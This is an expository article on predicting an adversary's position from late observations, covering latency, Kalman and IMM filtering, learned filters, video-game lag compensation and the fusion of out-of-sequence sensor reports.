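# Predicting an adversary's position and actions from late observations

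## What a late observation tells you

Predicting an adversary from late observations means working out where an opponent is now, and what the opponent will do next, from reports that describe a past moment. Anyone who tracks a moving object has a mild form of this problem, because signals take time to travel and people and computers take time to read them. Air traffic controllers, drone pilots and players of online games all act on slightly old information. The problem is harder in war because the opponent may try to make the last sighting useless by turning, stopping, hiding or sending out a decoy before anyone acts on it. The problem draws on estimation theory, which covers how best to estimate the state of a moving object from imperfect measurements, and game theory, which covers what opponents should do when each knows that the other is choosing too.

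Engineers describe a moving object by its *state*, the quantities that fix its situation at one moment, usually position and velocity. A radar or camera measures quantities related to the state, such as distance and bearing, with some error. A computer combines successive measurements into a *track*, a running estimate of one object's state. *From Radio Measurements to Sensing Services* (Lin, 2026) simulates a small example in which mobile-phone base stations follow five drones by radio echo. Three sites send their measurements to a central tracker, which works out which measurements belong together and updates an estimated position and velocity for each drone. Combining reports from several sensors into one estimate is called *sensor fusion*. Lin updates the estimates with a version of the Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting the state and correcting the prediction with a new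 measurement.

### Where the time goes

*Latency* is the time between an event and when somebody can use a report of it. Part of that time passes before the sensor detects the event. In a system called ADS-B, for example, aircraft broadcast their own positions. According to *Benefits*, a page about ADS-B by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, these broadcasts update an aircraft's position almost every second, while radar can take 5 to 12 seconds. If an aircraft turns just after the radar sweeps past it, it still appears to the controller to be flying straight until the next sweep.

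Then a computer has to turn the raw signal into a position, which can be quick. *A Survey and Taxonomy of Latency Compensation Techniques for Network Computer Games* (Liu, Xu and Claypool, 2021) gives about 25 milliseconds from a mouse click to the changed picture on a fast games machine, and over 200 milliseconds for some combinations of console and television. But the delay can also keep growing. Lin points out that if each scan takes longer to process than the interval between scans, a system that handles them one at a time builds up a queue.

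Transmission is the part of delay most people think of, and public figures for it vary considerably. *Effects of Unmanned Aircraft Voice Communication Delay* (Hayashi, Keeler and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates of the technically achievable one-way delay on an unmanned aircraft's control link: 226 milliseconds over ground stations and 720 through a geostationary satellite. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre) puts the one-way delay between 0.25 and 1.0 seconds for military drones flown from another continent. *11th ATKS paves way with training*, a US Air Force article by Campbell, gives a delay of about one second as the reason for stationing separate crews near the runway to land the aircraft by direct radio link. In an undated item in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor*, an officer attributes the same arrangement with the early Predator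 drone to a six-second satellite delay. That is the highest public figure and probably a poor guide to present links.

People often add more delay than the link does. Hayashi and colleagues cite an average of 3.3 seconds between the end of a controller's instruction to turn and the start of the pilot's reply. That average is for routine instructions to trained people who expect them. A decision that needs a second look or someone else's approval can take far longer.

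The last delay is the time until the action takes effect. The command travels over its own link, so a remote pilot faces a transmission delay twice, once in seeing and once in acting, and Thirtyacre counts both. The physical response then adds more time, for which there is no typical figure. A camera may take a fraction of a second to turn, and a patrol car may take several minutes to arrive.

### The prediction horizon

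The *prediction horizon* is the age of the newest observation plus the time until an action based on it takes effect. The person acting has to predict over this whole period, which is always longer than the communication delay alone, and often much longer.

Suppose a vehicle travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and can accelerate, brake or swerve at up to 3 metres per second squared, roughly the deceleration of a car braking firmly. If it keeps its course and speed, it covers 30 metres in 2 seconds, 75 metres in 5 and 150 metres in 10.

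Suppose an operator who takes 3.3 seconds to react is pointing a remote camera at this vehicle over a satellite link with the 720-millisecond delay. The picture is 0.72 seconds old when it arrives, and the command reaches the camera 4.02 seconds later, so the horizon is about 4.7 seconds even if the camera turns instantly. If the vehicle holds its course, it will by then be 71 metres ahead of its last seen position, but an operator who allowed only for the delay of the incoming picture would aim 11 metres ahead. If the sensor looks only once every 5 seconds, the newest sighting may be almost 5 seconds older, which brings the horizon close to 10 seconds and the distance close to 150 metres.

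Tracking software can hide this, because it usually shows a position already projected forward to the present. Lin separates the time an estimate refers to from the time of the latest observation used to make it. In his example, a sensor observes a drone at 1.0 seconds, the report arrives at 1.4, and the tracker projects the estimate forward for use at 1.6. The estimate describes the drone at 1.6 seconds, but the evidence for it is 0.6 seconds old. A user who accepts nothing older than half a second should reject it, but would wrongly accept it if they measured its age from the report's arrival, which gives only 0.2 seconds.

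### Faults that resemble delay

A low update rate is easily mistaken for latency, but either can occur without the other. A video feed may deliver thirty pictures a second, each 3 seconds old, while a scout may telephone once an hour and describe what he sees as he speaks. The feed is the more misleading of the two because it looks smooth and current. Aviation rules set separate limits for update rate and latency. EASA's *CS ACNS.D.ADSB.110 Horizontal position and velocity data refresh rate*, a European certification standard, requires a new position at least once a second, and a neighbouring clause limits the total latency of the broadcasting equipment to 1.5 seconds.

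The parts of a single machine can also run at different rates. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a small drone whose camera software runs at about 30 cycles a second, its route planner at 10 and its flight controller at 200, while its map of the surroundings changes about twice a second. The controller can correct the drone's course about a hundred times between map updates, but however fast it runs, it cannot steer round an obstacle that the map does not yet contain.

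Delay can also vary from one report to the next, which engineers call jitter. In remote control, the network is usually the main cause of both latency and jitter, according to *Real-time Video Prediction With Fast Video Interpolation Model and Prediction Training* (2025), and each device along the way adds processing time. An observer can allow for a delay of known length. If the delay varies by 0.4 seconds and the reports carry no time of observation, this alone makes the abstract vehicle's position uncertain by 6 metres. Reports may also arrive in the wrong order. Stamping each report with its time of observation solves both problems if the clocks agree, but it doesn't shorten the delay.

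Measurement noise is error in the observation itself and is present even without delay. Lin explains that an error in range displaces the estimate along the line of sight, while an error in angle displaces it sideways by an amount that grows with the target's distance. Averaging several independent measurements removes much of the noise, but it does not remove a bias that the reports share, such as one from a site whose compass is off, or make old observations more recent.

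### Interpolation and extrapolation

An observer who holds a series of dated positions can do two quite different things with them. *Interpolation* estimates a past state from observations on both sides of it in time. *Extrapolation*, also called prediction, estimates a state later than the newest observation. In the simplest version of each, with position x₁ observed at time t₁ and x₂ at the later time t₂:

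- interpolation, for a time t between the two: x(t) = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁)(t − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁)
- extrapolation, for a time t after both: x(t) = x₂ + v₂(t − t₂), where v₂ is the velocity at t₂

Interpolation uses a second observation to fix the far end of the path, which extrapolation leaves unconstrained. Suppose that a sensor sees the abstract vehicle at full speed and that the driver brakes as hard as possible immediately afterwards. Two seconds later the vehicle has covered 24 metres, but extrapolation puts it at 30, an error of 6 metres. If a second sighting from that two-second mark then comes in, the observer can interpolate between the two sightings, with an error of at most 1.5 metres, halfway through the interval, and none at either end. Without the second sighting, the extrapolation error keeps growing. At 5 seconds the vehicle is standing still, 37.5 metres from where the sensor saw it,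 but the estimate puts it 75 metres away and still moving at full speed.

An observer with late reports can never interpolate the present, because that would take an observation from later than now. Waiting for a later report lets the observer interpolate the earlier moment, but by the time it arrives, the observer has a new present to estimate. An investigator can therefore interpolate to work out which road a vehicle took an hour ago, but someone trying to intercept it must extrapolate.

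Extrapolation over short spans of steady motion is accurate enough that aviation safety depends on it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) defines the total latency of an aircraft's position broadcast as the time between measuring the position and transmitting it. The limit is 2.0 seconds, according to the eCFR, the code's online edition, and the aircraft must compensate for all but 0.6 seconds of the latency by extrapolating its own position. An airliner stays close to a straight line in that time, and its crew isn't trying to mislead anyone about its position.

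### How video games get round it

Online shooting games have had to deal for decades with slow connections and opponents who do wish to mislead. *Server In-game Protocol Design and Optimization* (Bernier, 2001) explains how the games company Valve handled this. Each player's computer receives the other players' positions late, from a central server. If an opponent runs sideways at 500 units per second and his last reported position is 100 milliseconds old, extrapolation draws him 50 units further on. But players change direction abruptly, and the game's physics lets them turn on the spot, so the extrapolated figure is often in the wrong place and jumps when the true position arrives. For this reason, an earlier game, QuakeWorld, did not extrapolate beyond 100 milliseconds.

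Valve chose instead to show the past accurately. By default, its game Half-Life sends each player 20 updates a second and draws the other players where they were a further 100 milliseconds ago, so the position on the screen normally falls between two known ones. Valve's later Source engine does the same, according to the Valve Developer Community's *Source Multiplayer Networking*. The engine extrapolates only when several updates in a row go missing, and stops after a quarter of a second because the errors would grow too large.

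This leaves players aiming at places their opponents have already left. To correct for this, the server keeps one second of everyone's past positions. When a shot arrives, the server works out what moment the shooter was looking at, moves the other players back to where they stood then, judges the shot, and returns them to their current positions. This puts the target at a disadvantage. Bernier describes a player who is hit after running round a corner, and perhaps crouching behind a crate, because he was still in the open on the shooter's badly delayed screen.

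A game server can do this because its own records determine where everything in the game is, whereas no one's records determine where a real vehicle is. The Valve page adds that people in the real world do not notice the problem because light travels so fast. That is true for someone looking out of a window, but someone watching a satellite feed sees events late, as a game player does, and has no server to correct for the delay.

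Prediction in games also depends heavily on knowing what the mover intends. A player's own computer predicts that player's movement well because it has the keypresses and runs the same movement rules as the server. It doesn't have other players' keypresses, so predicting their movement would mean "literally predicting the future with no data", according to the Valve page. Even when the controls are known, predictions based on them don't stay accurate for long. *WorldCast* (2026), a paper on computer-generated multiplayer worlds, tested extrapolation over a minute from players' controls alone. The median error grew to 7.6 body widths, and only 2% of players ended the minute within two body widths of their estimated position. A method that also used the video kept the error near half a body width. Walls account for some of the gap, because a player can hold down the forward key and go nowhere.

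### Targets that ignore the observer and targets that do not

Lin's simulated drones fly straight at constant speed for six seconds, whether or not they are being watched. Being watched doesn't affect a drifting ship either, or a commuter in traffic, even though the commuter brakes and turns all the time. Such a target may be hard to predict, but it doesn't react to the predictor, so its past behaviour is a fair guide to its future behaviour. An observer can check old predictions against what happened, learn how large the errors usually are, and expect similar errors in future.

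A method that predicts commuters' movements very well may fail badly the first time it is used against an adversary who chooses its movements to defeat prediction. If the adversary suspects that the observer extends its last known course in a straight line, for example, it has a reason to turn as soon as it thinks it has been seen. A better model of the adversary's habits does not solve this problem, because the adversary can change its habits once it learns of the model. Mathematicians treat this as an evasion game, in which each side's best choice depends on the other's.

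An adversary can still be predictable, though. A fugitive on a mountain road with no turnings is easier to find than a tourist wandering about a city. Physics also limits an adversary as it does everyone else. The abstract vehicle cannot change its velocity by more than 6 metres per second in 2 seconds, whatever its driver intends.

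## Estimating a moving object and carrying the estimate forward

Straight-line extrapolation needs the target's velocity at the last sighting, but many sensors report only position. An observer can estimate velocity by dividing the distance between two sightings by the time between them, but the result is imprecise. If each sighting has a standard deviation (the typical size of its error) of 5 metres and the two are 2 seconds apart, a forecast 5 seconds ahead has a standard deviation of about 22 metres, even if the target holds its course exactly. Further sightings help if the observer has a rule for weighing each new one against the estimate from earlier ones, such as the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960.

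### Prediction and correction

The filter stores an estimate of the state together with a *covariance*, its calculation of how uncertain the estimate is and how the errors are related. For motion along a line, the state is a position p and a velocity v, and the covariance consists of three numbers, P, V and C. P and V are the variances (squared standard deviations) of the position and velocity errors. C measures how the two errors are related, and is positive when an estimate that is too far forward also tends to be too fast.

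Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor whose sensor measures only position. Their motion model includes the robot's own commands. Someone watching another person's vehicle doesn't have the commands, so that term drops out, and everything the driver does has to count as random acceleration. The strength of this acceleration is q, in the notation of Huang, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2017), in *Tracking a Maneuvering Target Using Two Heterogeneous Passive Sensors*. If q is 1 m²/s³, the velocity typically wanders by 1 metre per second in one second and by about 3 in ten. With a prime marking a predicted value, the prediction over T seconds is:

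- state: p′ = p + vT and v′ = v
- position variance: P′ = P + 2TC + T²V + qT³/3
- covariance of the two errors: C′ = C + TV + qT²/2
- velocity variance: V′ = V + qT

The estimate moves forward at its last velocity. Any doubt about the velocity becomes doubt about the position, and the terms in q allow for whatever the driver has done since. A position report z then arrives, with error variance r, and the filter corrects the prediction:

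- residual: e = z − p′, with expected variance S = P′ + r
- gains: K = P′/S for position and L = C′/S for velocity
- state: p = p′ + Ke and v = v′ + Le
- uncertainty: P = (1 − K)P′, C = (1 − K)C′ and V = V′ − LC′

The gain K is the share of the residual that goes into the new position. It is close to 1 when the prediction is much less certain than the measurement, and close to 0 when the prediction is much more certain. The filter also corrects the velocity, which the sensor doesn't measure, because a vehicle that is further along than predicted has probably been going faster than estimated. The next prediction starts from the corrected values, so the filter never has to store old reports.

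Suppose a filter starts with unrelated errors of 5 metres in position and 1 metre per second in velocity, and a sensor with a 5-metre error reports again after 2 seconds. With q at 1, the position variance grows from 25 to 31.7 square metres before the report and falls to 14.0 after it. The resulting standard deviation of 3.7 metres is smaller than that of either the prediction or the sensor alone.

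When the motion and the measurements are linear and all the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), no estimator has a smaller mean squared error than the Kalman filter. Real measurements are often not linear. A radar, for example, measures distance and angle, which are related to position through square roots and trigonometry. The extended Kalman filter replaces this curved relationship with a straight-line approximation near the current estimate, while the unscented Kalman filter passes a few carefully placed sample points through the true relationship. According to Gammelli and colleagues, the extended filter's estimate can diverge from the target altogether if the relationship curves strongly over the range of uncertainty.

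### How uncertainty grows without a new report

If no report arrives for τ seconds, the filter can only predict, and the error in its predicted position has three sources. The error in the starting position stays as it was. The error in the starting velocity displaces the estimate by τ times its size. The remaining error comes from the accelerations since the last report. A brief acceleration a at time s, lasting ds, changes the velocity by a·ds, and this change has τ − s seconds in which to displace the vehicle. If accelerations at different moments are unrelated, the variances of these small displacements add up to q∫(τ − s)²ds from 0 to τ, which is qτ³/3. If the starting errors are also unrelated, the total is:

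position variance after τ seconds = P + τ²V + qτ³/3

With starting errors of 5 metres and 1 metre per second, and q at 1 m²/s³, the three parts are, in square metres:

| Time without a report | Starting position | Starting velocity | Random acceleration | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 25 | 4 | 2.7 | 5.6 m |
| 5 s | 25 | 25 | 41.7 | 9.6 m |
| 10 s | 25 | 100 | 333.3 | 21 m |

With a delay of 2 seconds, most of the variance comes from the starting position, so a more accurate sensor would help a good deal. At 10 seconds, almost three quarters of it comes from what the driver may have done in the meantime. A perfect starting position would then reduce the standard deviation only from 21.4 to 20.8 metres, while halving the delay would reduce it to 9.6 metres. For the camera operator, whose prediction horizon is 4.7 seconds, the standard deviation is about 9 metres.

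After a filter has been running for a while, its position and velocity errors are usually correlated, so the formula needs the additional term 2τC. Leaving that term out makes the forecast look more certain than it is.

A driver who is braking now will probably still be braking half a second later, so it is crude to assume that accelerations at different moments are unrelated. *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* (Pulford, 2015) describes the classic remedy, which R. A. Singer published in 1970. Singer's model adds acceleration to the state and lets it fade gradually. The correlation between accelerations at two moments falls off as e^(−α|t|), where t is the time between them and α is small for a slow turn and large for a quick evasive one. Over times much shorter than 1/α, the acceleration is nearly constant, and the position error it causes grows with the square of the delay.

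### Smoothing and responsiveness

The choice of q also determines how strongly a filter responds to each new report. With a small q, the filter treats its prediction as reliable, so the gains are small and sensor noise largely averages out, but the filter responds slowly when the target changes its motion. Blom, Yang and Bar-Shalom, in *IMM Estimator in Multisensor Multitarget Tracking*, compare these filters to the low-pass filters of electronics, which let slow changes through and suppress fast ones. Turns and noise are both fast changes, so a filter that suppresses noise also suppresses its response to turns.

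Suppose the filter from the earlier example receives reports every 2 seconds, and the abstract vehicle, moving at 15 metres per second, starts braking at 3 metres per second squared immediately after the starting moment. Both reports happen to be exactly right, although the filter allows for errors of 5 metres. A second filter is identical except that its q is 20.

| | Position at 2 s | Speed at 2 s | Position at 4 s | Speed at 4 s |
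|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 24 m | 9 m/s | 36 m | 3 m/s |
| Filter with q = 1 | 26.6 m | 14.6 m/s | 44.3 m | 11.5 m/s |
| Filter with q = 20 | 25.4 m | 12.7 m/s | 37.6 m | 6.5 m/s |

The first report is 6 metres short of the prediction. With q at 1, the filter allows for residuals of about 7.5 metres, so this one looks like ordinary sensor noise and the estimated speed barely changes. By the second report, the residual is almost 20 metres, but the estimated position is still 8 metres too far ahead and the estimated speed is nearly four times the true speed.

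The same thing happens when the vehicle turns a corner. Its velocity along the old course falls as if it were braking, while its velocity across that course rises from zero. A filter tuned for straight motion lags behind both changes, so its track overshoots the corner before coming back to the vehicle's path.

The responsive filter does much better here but worse when the vehicle holds its course. A 5-metre error in the second report would by itself shift a forecast 5 seconds ahead by 15 metres in the responsive filter and by 7 metres in the smooth one. Pulford describes another drawback of raising q. A tracker usually accepts a report as belonging to the target only if it falls within a region around the prediction, and this region grows with the stated uncertainty. A wider region lets in more false reports, and a false report off to one side looks very much like the start of a turn.

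How much a single filter loses by the compromise depends on the target and the sensor. In 2003 Kirubarajan and Bar-Shalom combined the uncertainty of the target's motion, the measurement error and the interval between looks into a "maneuvering index". In their simulations, a filter with several motion models did better than a single Kalman filter when the index was above a certain value. *IMM vs Kalman Filter*, a repeat of the experiment at the Technion in Israel, found a smaller improvement, so the threshold is probably only a rough guide.

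### Several motion models at once

An aircraft mostly flies straight and occasionally turns, and no single value of q suits both. A tracker that followed every possible history of straight flight and turning would have over a million to follow after 20 reports, because the number doubles with each report. The *interacting multiple model* (IMM) filter, which Blom introduced in 1984 and developed with Bar-Shalom, needs only one Kalman filter per model.

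Each model has a weight μ, the probability that the target is currently following it, and there is a fixed probability π of switching from any model to any other between reports. At the start of a cycle, the filter works out how likely each model has become after possible switches: cⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢⱼμᵢ. Each Kalman filter then starts from a blend of all the previous estimates, in which the other models count for more if the target may just have switched from them. The filters predict and correct separately. Finally, the weights change according to how well each model predicted the report:

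μⱼ = Λⱼcⱼ / Σᵢ Λᵢcᵢ

Here Λⱼ is the likelihood of the report under model j. It is high when the residual is small compared with the residuals the model allows for. The overall estimate is the average of the separate estimates, weighted by μ, and its covariance includes the differences between the separate estimates.

Suppose an IMM runs the two filters from the table. The smooth model has a weight of 0.9 just before the first report, and the chance of a switch between reports is one in twenty. After the first report of the braking vehicle, the smooth model's weight rises slightly, to 0.91, because a residual of 6 metres is slightly more likely under it than under the looser model. After the second report, its weight drops to 0.49. The combined estimate is then 41 metres and 8.9 metres per second, which is between the two filters' estimates and still far from the truth.

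If the reports arrive 2 seconds late, the second report becomes usable at 6 seconds, when the vehicle has already been standing still for a second at 37.5 metres. The IMM's estimate, projected forward to that moment, is 21 metres too far along, compared with 30 for the smooth filter alone and 13 for the responsive one. The responsive filter is the most accurate while the vehicle is braking, but the IMM is attractive because it behaves almost like the smooth filter on long straight stretches and still recovers faster than that filter at a turn.

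Blom and colleagues recall that the Netherlands aerospace laboratory NLR at first judged the work esoteric, but changed its view when the method performed well on live radar data. For air traffic control, the method used models of steady flight, a change of speed, a left turn and a right turn. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, based its ARTAS tracking system largely on this design, and 43 of its member states now use ARTAS.

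Small manoeuvres are harder to detect. In *Reference-Filter-Driven Transition Probabilities for IMM-Based Satellite Maneuver Detection*, Han, Choi and Kong (2026) simulated four orbiting cameras that observed a geostationary satellite every 60 seconds while its operator changed its course without notice. A standard IMM detected a velocity change of 10 metres per second in nearly every run, with a median delay of 4 minutes. When the change was 1 metre per second, it declared a manoeuvre in only 6% of runs, compared with 11% when there was no manoeuvre. Raising the switching probability from 0.001 to 0.3 doubled the error in undisturbed flight and still did not make the small changes detectable.

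Some of the difficulty comes from blending, which pulls the straight-motion filter towards the manoeuvring one after a manoeuvre. The straight-motion filter's residuals therefore stay small, and the evidence of a manoeuvre fades. Some newer versions of the IMM use these residuals to adjust the switching probability, so they have the same problem. Han and colleagues instead ran a separate straight-motion filter that took no part in the blending, and raised the switching probability when that filter's residuals grew. This method detected 80% of the 1-metre-per-second velocity changes along the orbit and 98% of those across it, with false alarms in 3% of undisturbed runs. The median detection delays for these small changes were still 107 and 42 minutes, respectively.

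An IMM cannot detect a manoeuvre before a report of it arrives. After the newest report there are no residuals, so only the fixed switching probabilities can change the model weights. They gradually make a turn more likely, which widens the stated uncertainty, but they do this equally whether or not the driver is about to turn. If left and right turns are equally likely, the combined estimate continues straight ahead, where neither turn would take the vehicle.

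### Particle filters and learned filters

That last problem comes from averaging. When a vehicle goes out of sight just before a fork in the road, a single bell curve puts its peak in the field between the two branches. A *particle filter* instead represents the state by many samples, often about a thousand, each a guess at the complete state. In the cycle Gammelli and colleagues describe, the filter moves every sample forward with its own random disturbance and weights it by how well it fits the new report. It then draws a fresh set in which well-fitting samples appear several times and poor ones tend to vanish. At the fork, some samples follow each branch, and the next sighting removes most of those on the wrong one. The method takes more computation, and it still needs a motion model that gives each branch a sensible share of the samples.

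Other researchers have tried to learn parts of the filter from data. *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (2026) distinguishes methods that correct the filter's output, methods that learn the motion model or noise levels, and methods that learn the gain. KalmanNet, the best-known gain-learning method, keeps the prediction step and replaces the formula for the gain with a neural network.

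The improvement can be large on simulated paths. *IMMNet* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined four KalmanNets, one for each type of motion, with another network that sets their weights. Its average position error was 0.29 metres, against 1.32 for the best of three conventional IMMs, and it did not jump when the target changed its motion, as theirs did. The comparison somewhat favours the learned method, because each test path lasted 400 seconds and changed its type of motion at two random moments, just like the training paths. The conventional filters used a one-in-five chance of a change at every step and a fixed noise level, although the true level varied from path to path.

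Real traffic has been a harder test. Mehrfard, Duraisamy, Haag and Geiss found in *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based State Estimation* (2024) that the original KalmanNet was less accurate and less stable than an IMM on car radar data. A Mercedes-Benz team including the same four then adapted KalmanNet to several sensors and types of road user. In *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026), the team reports that the new version had a mean error of 2.1 metres along one axis on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, compared with 4.4 and 6.4 metres for two conventional trackers. The medians were much closer, at 0.26, 0.26 and 0.38 metres respectively, so most of the gain came from avoiding occasional very large errors. The team had not tuned the conventional trackers intensively to the data, which may account for some of the difference.

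The figures on stated uncertainty matter more to anyone who has to act on a forecast. If a filter's covariance is right, 90% of its errors fall within a range that can be calculated in advance. On nuScenes, 60% of the new filter's position errors fell within that range, compared with 34% and 37% for the conventional filters. The conventional filters were badly overconfident. Their squared position errors, scaled by their stated variances, should have averaged 2, but averaged 259 and 1,198 even without the worst 5% of cases. The new filter averaged 4.5. Learning the covariance doesn't guarantee that it will be right. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025), a French study, tested a filter that learns both its gain and its covariance. The filter's estimates stayed accurate when the measurement noise differed from the noise in training, but its stated covariances did not always match the actual errors.

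### What the stated error assumes

Some overconfidence comes from poor tuning, which more data can correct. The problem is deeper when the target is an adversary, because every standard deviation in this section assumes that the target's departures from the motion model are random and independent of the observer. The term qτ³/3 grows as slowly as it does because random braking and speeding up partly cancel, but a driver's deliberate braking does not.

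The formula gives a standard deviation of 9.6 metres after 5 seconds, which makes the abstract vehicle's 37.5-metre error roughly a one-in-ten-thousand event, even though any driver can cause it by braking hard.

Raising q to about 7 m²/s³ makes the same braking an error of two standard deviations, and under a normal distribution errors at least that large occur about one time in twenty. But this also raises the standard deviation at 10 seconds from 21 to 50 metres, and the one-in-twenty probability is still wrong, because an adversary who has noticed the observer can brake every time. A bound based on physical limits avoids this problem but doesn't show which movements are likely.

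Even with several models, an IMM with fixed switching probabilities gives a turn the same chance whether or not the target has just seen a drone overhead. The paths used to train IMMNet likewise changed direction at random times. Neither filter models a driver who waits for the drone to pass and then turns, and the first evidence of this behavior will be a report that arrives after the turn.

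## Combining sensors whose reports arrive late or out of order

Sensors that watch the same object rarely report equally fast. Suppose a nearby radar reports a vehicle's position almost at once, while a distant camera takes 2 seconds to send and process each picture. By the time a picture arrives, the tracker has already processed radar reports from later moments, which makes the picture an *out-of-sequence measurement*. An ordinary Kalman filter cannot properly use such a measurement because it keeps only its latest estimate and moves that estimate only forward in time.

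Treating an old report as current makes the track less accurate. Suppose the earlier filter with q at 1 m²/s³ has just predicted the vehicle's position correctly, and a report from 2 seconds ago arrives without a timestamp. At 15 metres per second, the report puts the vehicle 30 metres too far back. The filter weights the report as if it were fresh, moving the estimated position back by 17 metres and lowering the speed by 2 metres per second, as if the vehicle had braked. The stated error falls from 5.6 metres to 3.7, even though the estimate is now worse. The next radar report moves the track forward again. If every report were 2 seconds late, the track would settle about 30 metres behind the vehicle at roughly the right speed, but a mixture of old and fresh reports makes it jump back and forth.

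*An Asynchronous Two-Speed Kalman Filter for Real-Time UUV Cooperative Navigation* (Li, López-Benítez and colleagues, 2026) simulated underwater vehicles that correct their own positions using sound messages from a leader. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in water, and with network queues the delay can reach tens of seconds. A filter that treated every message as current had a typical error of 1.1 metres when the delay was 10 seconds, 15.5 metres at 20 seconds and more than 50 metres at 30 seconds. At 10 seconds it did about as well as methods that allowed for the delay, perhaps because the position estimates relied mostly on the vehicles' own motion sensors, which had no delay. An observer tracking somebody else's vehicle would not have readings from sensors on board that vehicle.

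### What a tracker can do with a late report

The tracker can discard a late report. Maskell, Everitt and colleagues remark in *Multi-Target Out-of-Sequence Data Association* that many people advocate ignoring such reports. This takes no computing and does little harm if another sensor is both prompt and accurate. But if the best sensor is always the slowest, the tracker discards its best evidence.

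The tracker can also hold every report until the slowest sensor has had time to deliver, then sort the reports by time of observation and process them in order. The filter needs no change, but every sensor's reports are used as late as the slowest sensor's. This hardly matters when the delays are short. The racing car in *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (Cellina, Corno and Savaresi, 2025) collects laser and radar reports for about 30 milliseconds at a time, sorts them, and projects the result forward to the present.

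When a report misses that window, the car's software rolls back to its last estimate from before the late observation, applies the late report, and then reapplies the reports of all later observations. The result is the same as if everything had arrived in order. With this system, the car overtook others autonomously at up to 275 km/h. Rolling back requires memory to store past estimates and reports, and computing time that grows with the delay, so designers usually limit how late a report can be. Fadili, Lecrosnier and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an Uncertainty-Aware Late Fusion Algorithm*, used the same approach for road traffic and discarded anything more than 500 milliseconds out of date.

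Another method enlarges the state to include the vehicle's position and velocity at many past moments as well as the present. A late report is then an ordinary measurement of one of the past states. The covariance records how errors at different moments are related, so a correction to the past also corrects the present. However, the covariance needs a block of numbers for every pair of moments. By the count in Zhang, Li and Zhu's *Optimal Update with Out-of-Sequence Measurements*, a state of four numbers takes about 6,500 numbers when kept for 20 moments and about 640,000 when kept for 200. The covariance is symmetric, so storing each repeated number only once roughly halves both figures. In the underwater simulation, a 30-second delay meant keeping 3,000 past states, which made the method impractical.

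Zhang and colleagues avoid this by computing the correction to the present directly. For position along a line, their update is:

p = p + U(z − p_d)/(P_d + r)

Here z is the late report and r is its error variance. p_d is the tracker's best estimate of where the vehicle was at the time of the observation, given the data received since, and P_d is the variance of that estimate. U is the covariance between the errors in the estimates of the past and present positions. If the vehicle has moved so erratically that these errors are nearly unrelated, U is close to zero and the late report barely changes the estimate of the present position.

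The tracker updates p_d, P_d and U while the report is outstanding, so it has nothing to replay when the report arrives. If the missing report and its observation time are known, the extra memory stays fixed however long the delay. If only the maximum delay is known, the tracker has to prepare for every possible observation time, so the memory grows in proportion to that delay, reaching about 7,200 numbers in the 200-moment case.

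Faster methods approximate this correction. Maskell and colleagues describe a widely used family of methods that replace all the reports since the late observation with a single equivalent report. Li and colleagues apply the late report to the saved estimate from that moment and carry the correction forward with the motion model. At a delay of 30 seconds, their error was 1.9 metres, twice that of a method that recalculated the whole recent path, but each step took 27 microseconds instead of about 3,500. Their method assumes that the vehicle makes no extreme, unmodelled manoeuvre during the delay. This is reasonable for a vehicle following its own search pattern, but an adversary may make such a manoeuvre.

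### When a late report still helps

Using a late report is worth the effort only if it still carries information about the present. A Kalman filter's estimate is a weighted sum of every report it has received, and each new report reduces the weight of the earlier ones. In the simplest case, where the target wanders at random and the filter's gain has settled at k, each new report multiplies the earlier weights by 1 − k. A report that arrives after j newer ones should therefore get a weight of k(1 − k)ʲ. *Exploring the Exponentially Decaying Merit of an Out-of-Sequence Observation* (Yoder, Baek and colleagues, 2018) uses this weight to measure whether a late report is worth using.

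The weight a late report should get depends heavily on the maneuvering index, which compares the target's unpredictability with the sensor's error. At an index of 0.1, the gain is about 0.1, and a report that arrives after five newer ones should still get 59% of the weight of a fresh one. At an index of 1, the gain is 0.62, so one newer report reduces the weight to 38% and two reduce it to 15%. Late reports are therefore most useful when the target moves steadily and the sensors are noisy, and they lose their value almost at once when the target is erratic and the sensors are accurate.

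An approximate method that gives old reports too much weight can be less accurate than one that ignores them. Yoder and colleagues simulated a target moving along a curved, arrowhead-shaped path at a nominal 5 metres per second. Reports came once a second and were 5 seconds late on average. An approximate filter that used every late report lagged behind the target in a bend, but became more accurate when it ignored reports older than about 5 seconds. In a related test, a filter that reprocessed everything did not get worse when it included older reports. However, it gained little from those more than 5 seconds old, and including them kept increasing its computing time. The cut-off came from their formula, but they chose one of its settings by experiment, so the exact figure is only a guide.

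Wu, Jiang and Wan (2015) similarly found in simulations that late reports helped most when the lag was short and not at all when it was long (*Tracking a maneuvering target in clutter with out-of-sequence measurements for airborne radar*).

These results mostly concern late reports that are no more accurate than the fresh ones. A late report from a much better sensor can be worth more than a fresh report from a poor one. Suppose one sensor reports the abstract vehicle's position immediately with an error of 20 metres. Another has an error of only 3 metres but reports late. If the velocity error is 1 metre per second and q is 1 m²/s³, the late report has this variance once the tracker has carried it forward by τ seconds:

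9 + τ² + τ³/3

The table gives the resulting standard deviations, along with those for the best combination of the two reports if their errors are independent.

| Delay of the precise report | Precise report, carried forward | Combined with the fresh 20 m report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| 2 s | 4.0 m | 3.9 m |
| 5 s | 8.7 m | 8.0 m |
| 10 s | 21 m | 14.5 m |
| 20 s | 55 m | 18.8 m |

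The precise sensor loses its advantage at a delay of about 9.6 seconds. Its report is still useful at that delay, because two independent reports of equal quality are better than one. At a delay of 20 seconds, the report adds very little.

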